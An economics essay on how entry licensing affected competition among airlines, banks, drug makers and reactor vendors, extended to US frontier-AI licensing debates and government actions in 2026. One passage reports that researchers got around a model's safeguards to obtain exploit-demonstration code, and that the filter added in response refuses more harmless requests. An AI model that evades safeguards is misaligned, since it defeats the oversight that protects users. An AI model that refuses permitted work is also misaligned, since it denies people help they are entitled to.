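Incumbents had a formal role in keeping rivals out. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became the Board's chairman in 1977, explained that the law made the Board judge each application separately and let every incumbent argue against it (Kahn (1979), in *Applications of Economics to an Imperfect World*). Trunk carriers faced the same obstacle when they applied to fly one another's routes, and had to show that they would not harm the airline already there. In 1958 one airline had at least 90% of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together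 had that share on another 57. Between 1970 and 1974, according to Joskow and colleagues, the Board refused even to hear existing airlines' applications for new routes.

The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, and California's regulator could not control entry until 1965. Several airlines competed between Los Angeles and San Francisco, where Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 in the mid-1960s. The lowest fare between Boston and Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, was $24.65 on the same kind of aircraft.

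High fares did not make the trunk carriers unusually profitable, because the carriers competed by offering more flights, which left more seats empty. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full, while competing airlines in California had filled 71% of their seats a decade earlier. Closed entry therefore earned the trunk carriers little extra profit, so they had less to lose from deregulation than one would expect from their fares.

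The airlines and their unions opposed deregulation anyway. The airlines' trade association warned that nearly 1,200 routes were at risk, but the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged that the association's methods and assumptions were often faulty. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that publicised the costs of the system. The same year, President Ford proposed a bill to remove regulation that, among other things, "bars entry of new firms", as a White House paper put it (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1975). Kahn then relaxed the rules using powers the Board already had, as James Saxon had done with bank charters.

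The industry's opposition to deregulation split before Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, as airlines feared different things. Continental, for example, had no routes east of Chicago, and it argued that rivals with eastern routes could feed their passengers onto flights to the West and take over the few routes that earned most of its profits. An airline with a broad network presumably had less reason to worry about this.

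By 1984, 47 new airlines had joined the 23 established ones. Congress had deregulated routes and fares but not safety, so the newcomers still needed safety approval from the Federal Aviation Administration. Entry surged once the needs test was gone, which is strong evidence that the test had been keeping airlines out.

Most of the newcomers soon failed or merged. Between 1984 and 1987, 48 airlines left the industry. By the end of 2011, only six of the 23 established airlines were still flying domestic routes. Six airlines each carried at least 5% of domestic traffic at that time, compared with the eleven trunk carriers of the late 1970s. After entry was opened, more companies tried to start airlines, but there were eventually fewer large airlines.

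The average route was nevertheless somewhat less concentrated. Its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell from about 5,500 in 1980 to 4,100 in 1986, and averaged about 4,600 in 2008–11. Mergers caused much of the rise after 1986. In the 1978 deregulation Act (*Public Law 95-504*), Congress had told the Board to prevent "unreasonable industry concentration", but antitrust policy was relatively lax when airline mergers peaked in the mid-1980s. Borenstein and Rose note that economists still debate how much of the consolidation stricter merger policy would have prevented.

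### Who defended branching limits

State governments first restricted bank expansion partly to raise money, according to Kroszner and Strahan's *What Drives Deregulation?* States sold bank charters, taxed banks and often owned shares in them, and a charter was worth more if it came with a local monopoly. They kept out banks from other states because those banks paid them no charter fees. In the early nineteenth century, banks supplied more than 10% of state revenue in a dozen states, and most of the revenue in Massachusetts and Delaware. The limits therefore served state budgets as well as incumbent banks, although small banks later became their main defenders.

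Kroszner and Strahan tested who mattered by studying when states let banks acquire others and turn them into branches. In 1970, 39 states still forbade this, and 36 of them changed their laws over the next quarter-century. The study relates the timing of repeal to conditions in each state through an equation of the form

*log of years until repeal = b₁ × small banks' share of assets + b₂ × other conditions + chance*

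A positive b₁ means that states with stronger small banks took longer. Small banks are those below the median size in their state, and on average they held 11% of bank assets. Where they held 16%, the wait was about 30% longer, which adds 4.7 years to the average wait of 15.8 years.

The table gives the effect of raising each condition by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varied.

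| Condition | Effect on repeal |
|---|---|
| Small banks' share of bank assets | 4.7 years later |
| Small banks' capital compared with large banks' | 2.4 years later |
| Size of the insurance industry, where banks could sell insurance | 3.5 years later |
| Share of businesses with fewer than 20 employees | 3 years earlier |
| Democratic control of state government | about 2 years later |

The effect of small banks' share is the most useful for testing capture theory. States where small banks had a larger share relaxed branching limits later. If legislators had been trying to help the public, these states should have acted sooner, because the limits did more harm where they sheltered more of the industry. The effect of small businesses is less useful for this test. Small businesses depended on banks for credit and stood to gain from competition, so a state with many of them might have acted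 sooner whether its legislature served the public or answered to lobbyists.

Branching limits also helped small banks survive, so the law had kept many of its own defenders in business. A state with unusually strict limits might have had many small banks because of those limits, but kept the limits longer for some other reason. Kroszner and Strahan checked whether the states that had banned branches altogether explained the link between small banks and longer-lasting limits, and the effect of small banks barely changed. The result for insurance was weaker, since it disappeared when they adjusted for regional differences.

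A House of Representatives vote in November 1991 fits the same explanation. Members voted 210 to 208 for an amendment to allow interstate branching, although the bill it belonged to later failed. Members from states where small banks held a larger share of assets were less likely to support the amendment, with a one-standard-deviation increase in that share lowering the chance of a vote in favour by about 17 percentage points.

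None of this explains why repeal began in the 1970s, after the branching laws had hardly changed for decades. Kroszner and Strahan point to new technology. There were no cash machines in 1970 and more than 61,000 in 1985. Customers could also use mail and telephone to save in money market funds, which grew from nothing to $242 billion over the same period. Lenders began to judge borrowers with standard scoring formulas, which reduced the value of a local banker's knowledge. These changes made a local monopoly less valuable to a small bank and gave large banks more to gain from entering its town. Small banks' share of the country's bank assets had begun to shrink before most states repealed their limits, so their political strength was probably declining too.

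### Borrowers who wanted fewer banks to choose from

Calomiris and Ramírez (2004) argue in *The Political Economy of Bank Entry Restrictions* that some borrowers, as well as bankers, had their own reasons to defend branching limits. They cite the Illinois referendum of 1924 as a sign of popular support. They also point out that most towns had several competing banks, so local bankers probably earned little monopoly profit for the limits to protect.

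Their explanation depends on where a bank can lend. If land prices fall in a farming county, a bank with branches across the state can stop lending there and lend in a county with better prospects. A bank with a single office has fewer alternatives, so it is more likely to keep lending to local farmers. A landowner who cannot move his farm might therefore accept a limit on branches as a kind of insurance, with higher interest rates in good years in exchange for a better chance of credit in bad ones.

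This insurance is worthwhile for landowners only if they are wealthy enough. In the model, a borrower who puts more of his own money into a project needs a smaller loan and is less tempted to gamble with the bank's money. Calomiris and Ramírez therefore predicted that landowners would support branching limits in rich states but not in poor ones, and their data from the 1920s fit the prediction. Support for the limits was lower where manufacturing was important. A manufacturer could move more easily than a farmer and often needed a larger loan than a single-office bank could provide.

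Single-office banks also earned 33% to 50% more than they would have without branching restrictions. Calomiris and Ramírez attribute most of the extra earnings to the added risk of lending in one place rather than to monopoly. If they are right, some customers supported the limits because they benefited too, which is harder to reconcile with the simplest version of capture theory. This does not contradict Kroszner and Strahan, since bankers and landowners could have wanted the same law.

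The two studies are harder to reconcile on bank failures. Calomiris and Ramírez note that 15 states relaxed their limits from 1920 to 1939, when banks were failing, only four did in the next four decades, and another 15 did in the 1980s, when banks were failing again. Kroszner and Strahan found that a state's bank failure rate did not affect when it relaxed its limits. Both could be right if failures turned opinion against the limits across the country. Because the federal government insured deposits, bank failures in Texas could also cost taxpayers in Ohio money.

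### The drug law that the industry did not request

The 1962 drug amendments fit capture theory badly. In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on drug prices that were openly hostile to the industry. He wanted to make companies license their patents to competitors after three years, which would probably have increased the number of firms selling each drug. The industry fought his proposals, and Congress dropped the one on patents. Then, in the summer of 1962, the thalidomide disaster created strong public support for stricter testing.

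Drug companies influenced what Congress left out, but public alarm explains the tighter approval rules better than lobbying does. The largest companies still seem to have gained from those rules afterwards.

Capture could still have affected how the FDA applied the law. The agency approves large companies' drugs faster, which might be a reward for their political influence. In Carpenter's model, however, even a neutral regulator approves them faster, because it needs less time to judge a firm it already knows. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) compared the two explanations in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, using 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000.

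Earlier studies had left out drugs that the FDA never approved. Including them more than doubled the estimated advantage of large companies, because small companies' drugs were more likely to remain unapproved. Fifteen months after submission, the FDA had approved more than 40% of the drugs from the largest companies and 15% of those from small ones.

Carpenter and his co-authors then accounted for the number of drugs each company had submitted before. This familiarity explained 30 to 55% of the advantage of size (the higher figure includes the effects of mergers). A company with 30 submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one. Pressure from patients and the news media for drugs against particular diseases explained another 15 to 20%.

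The evidence for political influence was much weaker. Foreign companies could not legally contribute to American campaigns, yet they received approval about two months sooner than American ones. Older companies, which had more time to build connections, waited longer than younger ones. Companies that spent more on lobbying did not consistently get faster decisions once the study controlled for their past submissions. The lobbying test is not very strong, because the spending figures came from 1997 and 1998, while some of the drugs were submitted as early as 1979.

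Frequent applicants might also do better because they have learned to write good applications. Carpenter and colleagues think what the FDA learns about companies matters more, partly because past submissions helped merged companies most. After a merger, the FDA has to get to know a new company, while the company usually keeps staff who already know the FDA. This evidence is indirect, and familiarity seems to have mattered less over time. After a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies for reviews, the estimated effect of past submissions fell by half, while company size still made a difference.

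The study also provides little evidence about influence earlier in the process. It leaves out drugs that companies abandoned before submitting them, and companies do most of their lobbying on research funding and general rules. Capture could affect funding and rules without changing how long drug reviews take. A delay costs a start-up waiting for its first approval the same amount whether the agency is captured or only cautious.

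### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

Closeness to an industry can also lead a regulator to admit more firms. The Atomic Energy Commission had to promote nuclear power as well as license it, and without its support fewer companies would probably have tried to sell reactors.

The CAB had a similar duty. Its law called for "the promotion, encouragement and development of civil aeronautics", which the Board took as a reason to protect existing airlines from competition. Those airlines already had customers they wanted to keep, whereas the Commission was trying to create an industry and needed companies willing to take part. The Atomic Energy Act also required the Commission to license applicants on a nonexclusive basis, while the aviation law gave the Board a needs test.

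Some companies, particularly General Electric and Westinghouse, still benefited more than others. But the demonstration programme had nothing like the 79 failed applications to fly trunk routes. The Commission seems to have favoured nuclear power over other sources of energy more than it protected established vendors from new ones.

Critics thought promoting nuclear power was making the Atomic Energy Commission careless about safety. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the Commission had not taken environmental law seriously enough. At hearings that began the next year, some of the government's own reactor researchers expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research to a new energy agency. The oil crisis contributed to the timing, because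 the government also wanted a single agency to develop every source of energy.

The split of the Atomic Energy Commission provides little evidence on whether a regulator without a duty to promote the industry would admit fewer firms. Utilities later cancelled the reactors they ordered from about that time on, so there were hardly any new applicants to compare.

### Why some barriers fell

Peltzman returned to capture theory in ProMarket in 2021, fifty years after Stigler's article. He concluded that the theory is better at explaining how regulation operates than how it begins or ends. Industries often resist new regulation, he wrote, but once it exists they usually have a large say in running it. They also learn how to deal with a particular agency, and would lose the value of that knowledge if the rules changed.

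His example comes from 1971, when he was on the staff of President Nixon's economic advisers and worked on a plan to bring more competition to trucking and railways. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the White House to drop it, because most members of Congress had trucking firms and a union branch in their districts. Four years later, as president, Ford wanted a deregulation bill to sign within 18 months. Inflation had made lower prices politically valuable, and the government was now paying for the losses of a bankrupt railway. The truckers and their union still objected, but Congress passed the reforms by 1980.

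Peltzman's distinction fits most of these cases. Airlines helped obtain the 1938 law and then played a large part in the CAB's hearings. Drug companies did not ask for the 1962 amendments. Drug review is also a partial exception to the idea that industry dominates regulation once it is running, since Carpenter and colleagues found little sign that political influence speeds up approvals.

Falling profits sometimes led to looser barriers and sometimes to tighter ones. Congress deregulated the trunk airlines shortly after they had come through five or six years of poor earnings, and states repealed branching limits sooner where small banks were short of capital. But in the 1930s, heavy losses led Congress to restrict entry into both banking and aviation. The difference may be that many people in the Depression blamed the losses on too much competition, while economists in the 1970s could show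 how regulation was raising costs.

Economists' evidence was not enough by itself to bring about deregulation. Richard Caves published a critical study of airline regulation in 1962, sixteen years before the Airline Deregulation Act. Joskow and colleagues discuss a theory in which experts keep producing solutions that politicians ignore until a crisis makes them look for one. On this account, the crisis in the 1970s was inflation combined with slow growth, and deregulation was a ready-made response, even though regulation could not have caused the crisis. Joskow and colleagues find this theory unsatisfying, because any policy a government adopts must have been somebody's idea first.

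The harm from keeping new firms out was easier to see when some places were outside the licensor's control. Low fares in California helped convince Congress that airlines could work without the Civil Aeronautics Board, and a bank whose home state refused to allow expansion could lobby other states. Between 1984 and 1988, 38 states joined agreements to admit one another's banks. Drug companies that want to sell to Americans have no such alternative, because no state can approve a new drug in place of the FDA. Reactor developers had little alternative to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until the Department of Energy began authorising test reactors under its 2025 programme.

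Looser barriers were also easier to win when the people who wanted entry could organise. Large banks had the money to lobby for branching, while someone who might have started an airline in 1955 had no company and few allies. Compensating incumbents could make agreement easier, as when the Hatch-Waxman Act gave brand-name drug companies longer patents and made approval cheaper for generic manufacturers.

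Needs tests and branching limits lost much of their force in these decades, but safety licences survived in all three industries that had them. Airlines still need safety certificates, drug companies must still prove that their products work, and operators of commercial reactors still need licences. Incumbents may find safety rules useful, but the rules do not depend on their support, because passengers, patients and people who live near reactors want them too. Fewer people defended local banks' protection from competitors once customers could use a cash machine in the next town.

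## Licensing of frontier AI developers: proposals and practice to 2026

No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or sells a general-purpose AI model, though people have proposed such a law since at least 2023. Even without such a law, the federal government held back two companies' most powerful models in the summer of 2026.

### Proposals to license the company, the training or the release

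Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023 for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. "Effort" could mean a company or a single project. His prepared testimony more specifically suggested licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above some threshold. He also said that new rules should not stop smaller companies and open-source projects from innovating. Christina Montgomery of IBM, another witness, preferred rules for particular uses of AI to rules for the technology itself.

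Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led that subcommittee, published a short framework in September 2023. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The company would therefore hold the licence, although most of the conditions concern its models.

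Governments could also require licences at other stages of the work. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, distinguishes between assembling computing hardware, training a model and releasing it to customers. Microsoft, for example, might need a licence for the data centre in which OpenAI trains a model, while OpenAI would need one licence to train the model and another to release it. Smith thinks that regulating release alone would miss some dangers, since a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before its release. He also warns that extensive, complicated rules could keep a handful of companies dominant.

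The effect of a licence on a newcomer depends on the stage at which it is required. If the newcomer needs a licence to train a model, a refusal comes before it has spent most of its money. If it needs one only for release, it can train freely but may end up with an expensive model it cannot sell. A licence for data centres would fall mainly on cloud companies, so a start-up that rents its computers might never have to apply.

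All of these proposals describe standards tests, and none includes a needs test.

### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had until then opposed most AI regulation, but some officials began to compare their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press. President Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Lawfare reported that Sacks raised the concern that a "voluntary" review could become a de facto licensing regime.

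According to reports cited by The Washington Times (2026), the opposition to the order came from Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, while OpenAI supported it. The version that Trump signed on 2 June shortened the period for government review before release to 30 days.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had the same deadline to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

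Under section 3(c), nothing in that section of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as their authority for a licence, but it does not stop them from using powers they already have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Press reports that described the clause as a ban on licensing overstated its scope.

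### Export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

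Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter, it wrote, gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, and that holding all developers to the same standard would essentially stop new releases.

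The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic is an interested party, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often.

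The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the company called "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, lifted the remaining restrictions, writing to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Both models returned the next day. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to conditions that included proactively detecting and addressing security risks.

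### OpenAI's limited preview

In late June, before the controls on Anthropic had ended, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. This was the first time the American government had asked a domestic company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened the model to around 20 companies. It told Roytburg and Nolan that the process involved sending names to the government and receiving feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

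OpenAI called this a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

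Control over access continued after the release. In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use both companies' most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the companies had previously made that choice themselves and that the White House still described participation as voluntary.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, but officials told a handful of technology companies at a meeting that the government would not publish it. Semafor reported that some in the industry worried that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. A start-up preparing its first powerful model would have this problem, while its largest competitors would know what officials expected.

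### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. The think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps did so together because the controls on Anthropic acted as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own customers, so OpenAI's consent was not entirely free.

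Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expected something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that an AI equivalent of the FDA would probably punish companies that were out of political favour. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the Commerce Department acted, which gives this worry some basis but does not prove that the controls were retaliation. The Center for American Progress itself acknowledges that they may have been legitimate.

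After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing was voluntary. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI itself told the public that the government had given it a green light. A week earlier, Lutnick had announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyse and approve" Fable 5, in the words of Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

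The export controls worked as an entry licence for part of Anthropic's business, because for 18 days the company needed a licence to give foreigners access. The official's reply is more accurate about GPT-5.6, since no known legal order stopped OpenAI from releasing it, although the company may not have felt free to refuse.

In both cases the government controlled the release of a model. It did not decide whether a company could exist or train a new model, though the order to Anthropic also applied inside the company, cutting off its foreign employees. Outsiders cannot read the August framework, so they cannot tell whether it contains a standards test, a needs test or neither.

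### Duties without prior permission

Other rules place duties on developers without making them wait for approval. The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the US House in July 2026. It would cover companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and would place greater duties on larger companies.

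| Type of developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and register |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification body |

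A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to move up a row. A start-up that had spent $2 billion but earned almost nothing would still have only the basic duties. Once it became "large", it would have 90 days to register, or until a year after the law took effect if that came later. This spares newcomers much of the cost.

Under the registration rule, a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without paying a fee and filing a disclosure statement, which mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The *Administrative Procedure Act* counts registrations as licences, but this rule gives officials no grounds for refusing a developer whose models they think unsafe. It could keep a company out only through the fee and the paperwork, which would be trivial for a business that has spent $1 billion.

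The bill's only entry licence would be for the verification bodies that assess the largest developers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. If few qualified, developers might have to compete for assessors' time. The bill calls for a yearly report on barriers to entry in the verification market.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated an earlier draft in June. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, judged that the draft did not create a system of licensing or review before sale, because it relied on private audits and gave no agency a veto over releases. The July bill comes closer to a veto, because it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending risk of contributing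 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Such an order would stop an activity that a developer was otherwise free to begin. It would have to describe the danger and state the criteria for lifting the suspension. Anthropic had complained that the government's letter of 12 June lacked specifics. The company wants the government's power to block unsafe models to rest on a clear statutory process.

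State laws are milder. California and New York require large developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and Illinois legislators passed a similar bill in 2026 that also requires independent audits. Zweifel-Keegan notes that these laws cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million, while the federal draft would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. At that maximum, a single violation lasting a year would bring a fine of $365 million, enough to matter even to a very large company.

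The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A developer whose training run passes 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's approval before release, though the Commission can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The Act also requires checks, many of them done by developers themselves, before AI systems are sold for high-risk uses such as hiring, but these requirements do not apply yet.

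### What the companies want

Altman had changed his position well before the government asked him to delay GPT-5.6. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring official approval to release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI's support for the June 2026 order is consistent with that view, since the order made review voluntary.

Anthropic is more willing to accept mandatory oversight. Even while objecting to the export controls, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research. If such commitments became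 mandatory for all developers, small companies would find them harder to meet than large ones.

The companies are also writing their own standards. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of "jailbreaks", techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also reportedly planning a standards body. A private standard does not by itself stop anyone from starting a company, but it could become a barrier if a law or the biggest customers required it, because newcomers would then have to meet requirements their rivals had written.

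Some company leaders want to go further and slow AI development together. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure, how well a model predicts text, misses much of what makes a model capable.

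A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to its competitors, so it has a reason to want them to agree to slow down too. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and an agreement to delay better models might break that law. This is the argument for an antitrust exemption, which large AI companies have sought.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for talks about safety. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it, which he treats as regulatory capture. The effect of an exemption would depend on what it covered. Permission to share information about dangerous flaws would do little to protect incumbents, whereas permission to agree on release dates would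 let them stop competing on the quality of their models. Neither permission alone would keep new companies out, and incumbents that slowed down might be easier to catch.

The companies' motives are hard to infer from their positions, because a developer that feared a disaster and one that wanted to burden its rivals would both ask for common rules. Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly opposed the June order, which shows that not all of the industry's leading figures expect to gain from government review.

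### How many frontier developers there are

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how close to the best a company must be to count. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. It finds that three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as developing frontier models, and gives DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese examples. These eight companies, six American and two Chinese, are a minimum, because the list omits, for example, xAI and Alibaba, which trains some of China's leading models.

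A rough equivalent for 2023 is the group of seven American companies that the White House invited that July to make voluntary commitments on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with a model among the very best | 1 (OpenAI) | 3 (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI) |
| American companies on the broader lists | 7 | 6, or 7 with xAI |
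| Chinese companies near the frontier | None clearly | At least 2 |

The first row starts at one because no rival clearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, until early 2024. The number of companies has risen slightly since 2023 by either measure, and Chinese companies account for the increase on the broader one. The two lists had different purposes, so a difference of one or two American companies between them is weak evidence of a real change.

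The totals also do not show some turnover. DeepSeek, Moonshot and xAI were all founded in 2023. Inflection effectively stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. In the firm-count identity, this is closer to a merger than a failure, although Inflection continued to exist as a company.

Counting firms by a legal definition would give a different trend. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a fixed amount of computing, which becomes cheaper over time. If the price of computing halved every two years, a company that can now afford a training run a fifth of that size would pass the threshold in less than five years without spending more, even if it were falling further behind the leaders. The number of legally defined "frontier developers" could therefore grow while the number of serious competitors shrank. The bill would let officials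 raise the threshold to prevent this, but not lower it.

Almost all of these companies grew up without needing a licence to train or release a model. China is a partial exception. Since 2023, companies there have had to complete a security assessment and a government filing before offering many AI services to the public. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that this filing system became a licensing regime once regulators began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. At least two Chinese companies have still come close to the frontier under these rules. The American controls of 2026 delayed two releases by less than three weeks each and came too late to explain why there were so few leading developers.

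## Which patterns would carry over to frontier AI

The effect of licensing on the number of banks, drug companies and reactor vendors depended on six conditions. The first two were how much the licence cost compared with a newcomer's other expenses, and the grounds on which officials could refuse it. The other four were the options open to firms and customers. Some applicants could go to a rival licensor, and some customers could use unlicensed substitutes. Incumbents could often buy entrants, and entrants could sometimes sell their work to licensed firms. Frontier AI resembles the older industries in some of these respects and differs sharply in others.

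### The cost of a licence and the cost of a model

Suppose a licence costs a developer $50 million, including extra testing and paperwork. The free-entry formula, N = √(S/F), gives the fall in the number of firms for different entry costs. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Cost of entry without the licence | Increase due to the licence | Fall in the number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 100% | 29% |
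| $500 million | 10% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 1% | 0.5% |

If entry costs $5 billion, a licence would have to cost nearly $1.2 billion to reduce the number of firms by 10%.

A newcomer would probably need more than $5 billion to match the leading AI companies today. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts data from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026. The most expensive single training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. OpenAI also had to pay its staff.

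Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what it costs to become a leading AI company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used about $10 billion of investors' money, on top of its revenue. A newcomer would start without that revenue, and competing has become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though part of the later figure presumably paid for serving customers. Newcomers may also pay more for the same computing power. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that short-term computing deals cost Anthropic much more than multi-year ones, and few start-ups can sign multi-year contracts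 of that size.

Following the leaders at a distance costs much less. Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed spending $141 million and $216 million respectively on computing for research over about a year, mostly in late 2024 and the first half of 2025. A $50 million licence would add 35% to MiniMax's figure and 23% to Z.ai's. In the formula, increases of that size in the cost of entry would lower the number of firms by 14% and 10%. These estimates are too high because the disclosed figures leave out staff, who accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a model in an earlier estimate by Epoch AI. If staff cost as much as computing, the number of firms would fall by about 8% and 5%. A licence that had little effect on the leaders could still reduce the number of companies behind them, unless the law exempted smaller developers.

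Denain and Wu asked whether followers save money by copying what works and skipping most of the experiments. If so, final training runs should take up a larger share of followers' budgets than of leaders' budgets. The share was 23% at MiniMax but 12% at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 10%, so the evidence from these three companies is inconclusive.

If a licence costs little compared with building the model, the closest historical case is reactor licensing. NuScale's $500 million application was about 5% of the estimated cost of its first plant. A system like drug approval would be harder on newcomers. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the required experiments, not from the agency's decision. The 1962 law may have multiplied the cost of a new drug by about 2.3. If testing rules multiplied the cost of an AI model by the same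 amount, the formula implies there would be 34% fewer developers, however much a model costs to build. The government's tests in 2026 took only weeks, so there is no sign yet that testing would raise costs that much.

Waiting for a licence could easily cost a developer more than the licence itself. At 10% interest, a developer that has spent $5 billion loses about $120 million over a three-month wait. If every developer waits equally long, their models still reach the market in the same order, but a newcomer whose review takes three months longer than its rivals' may release a model that customers already consider outdated.

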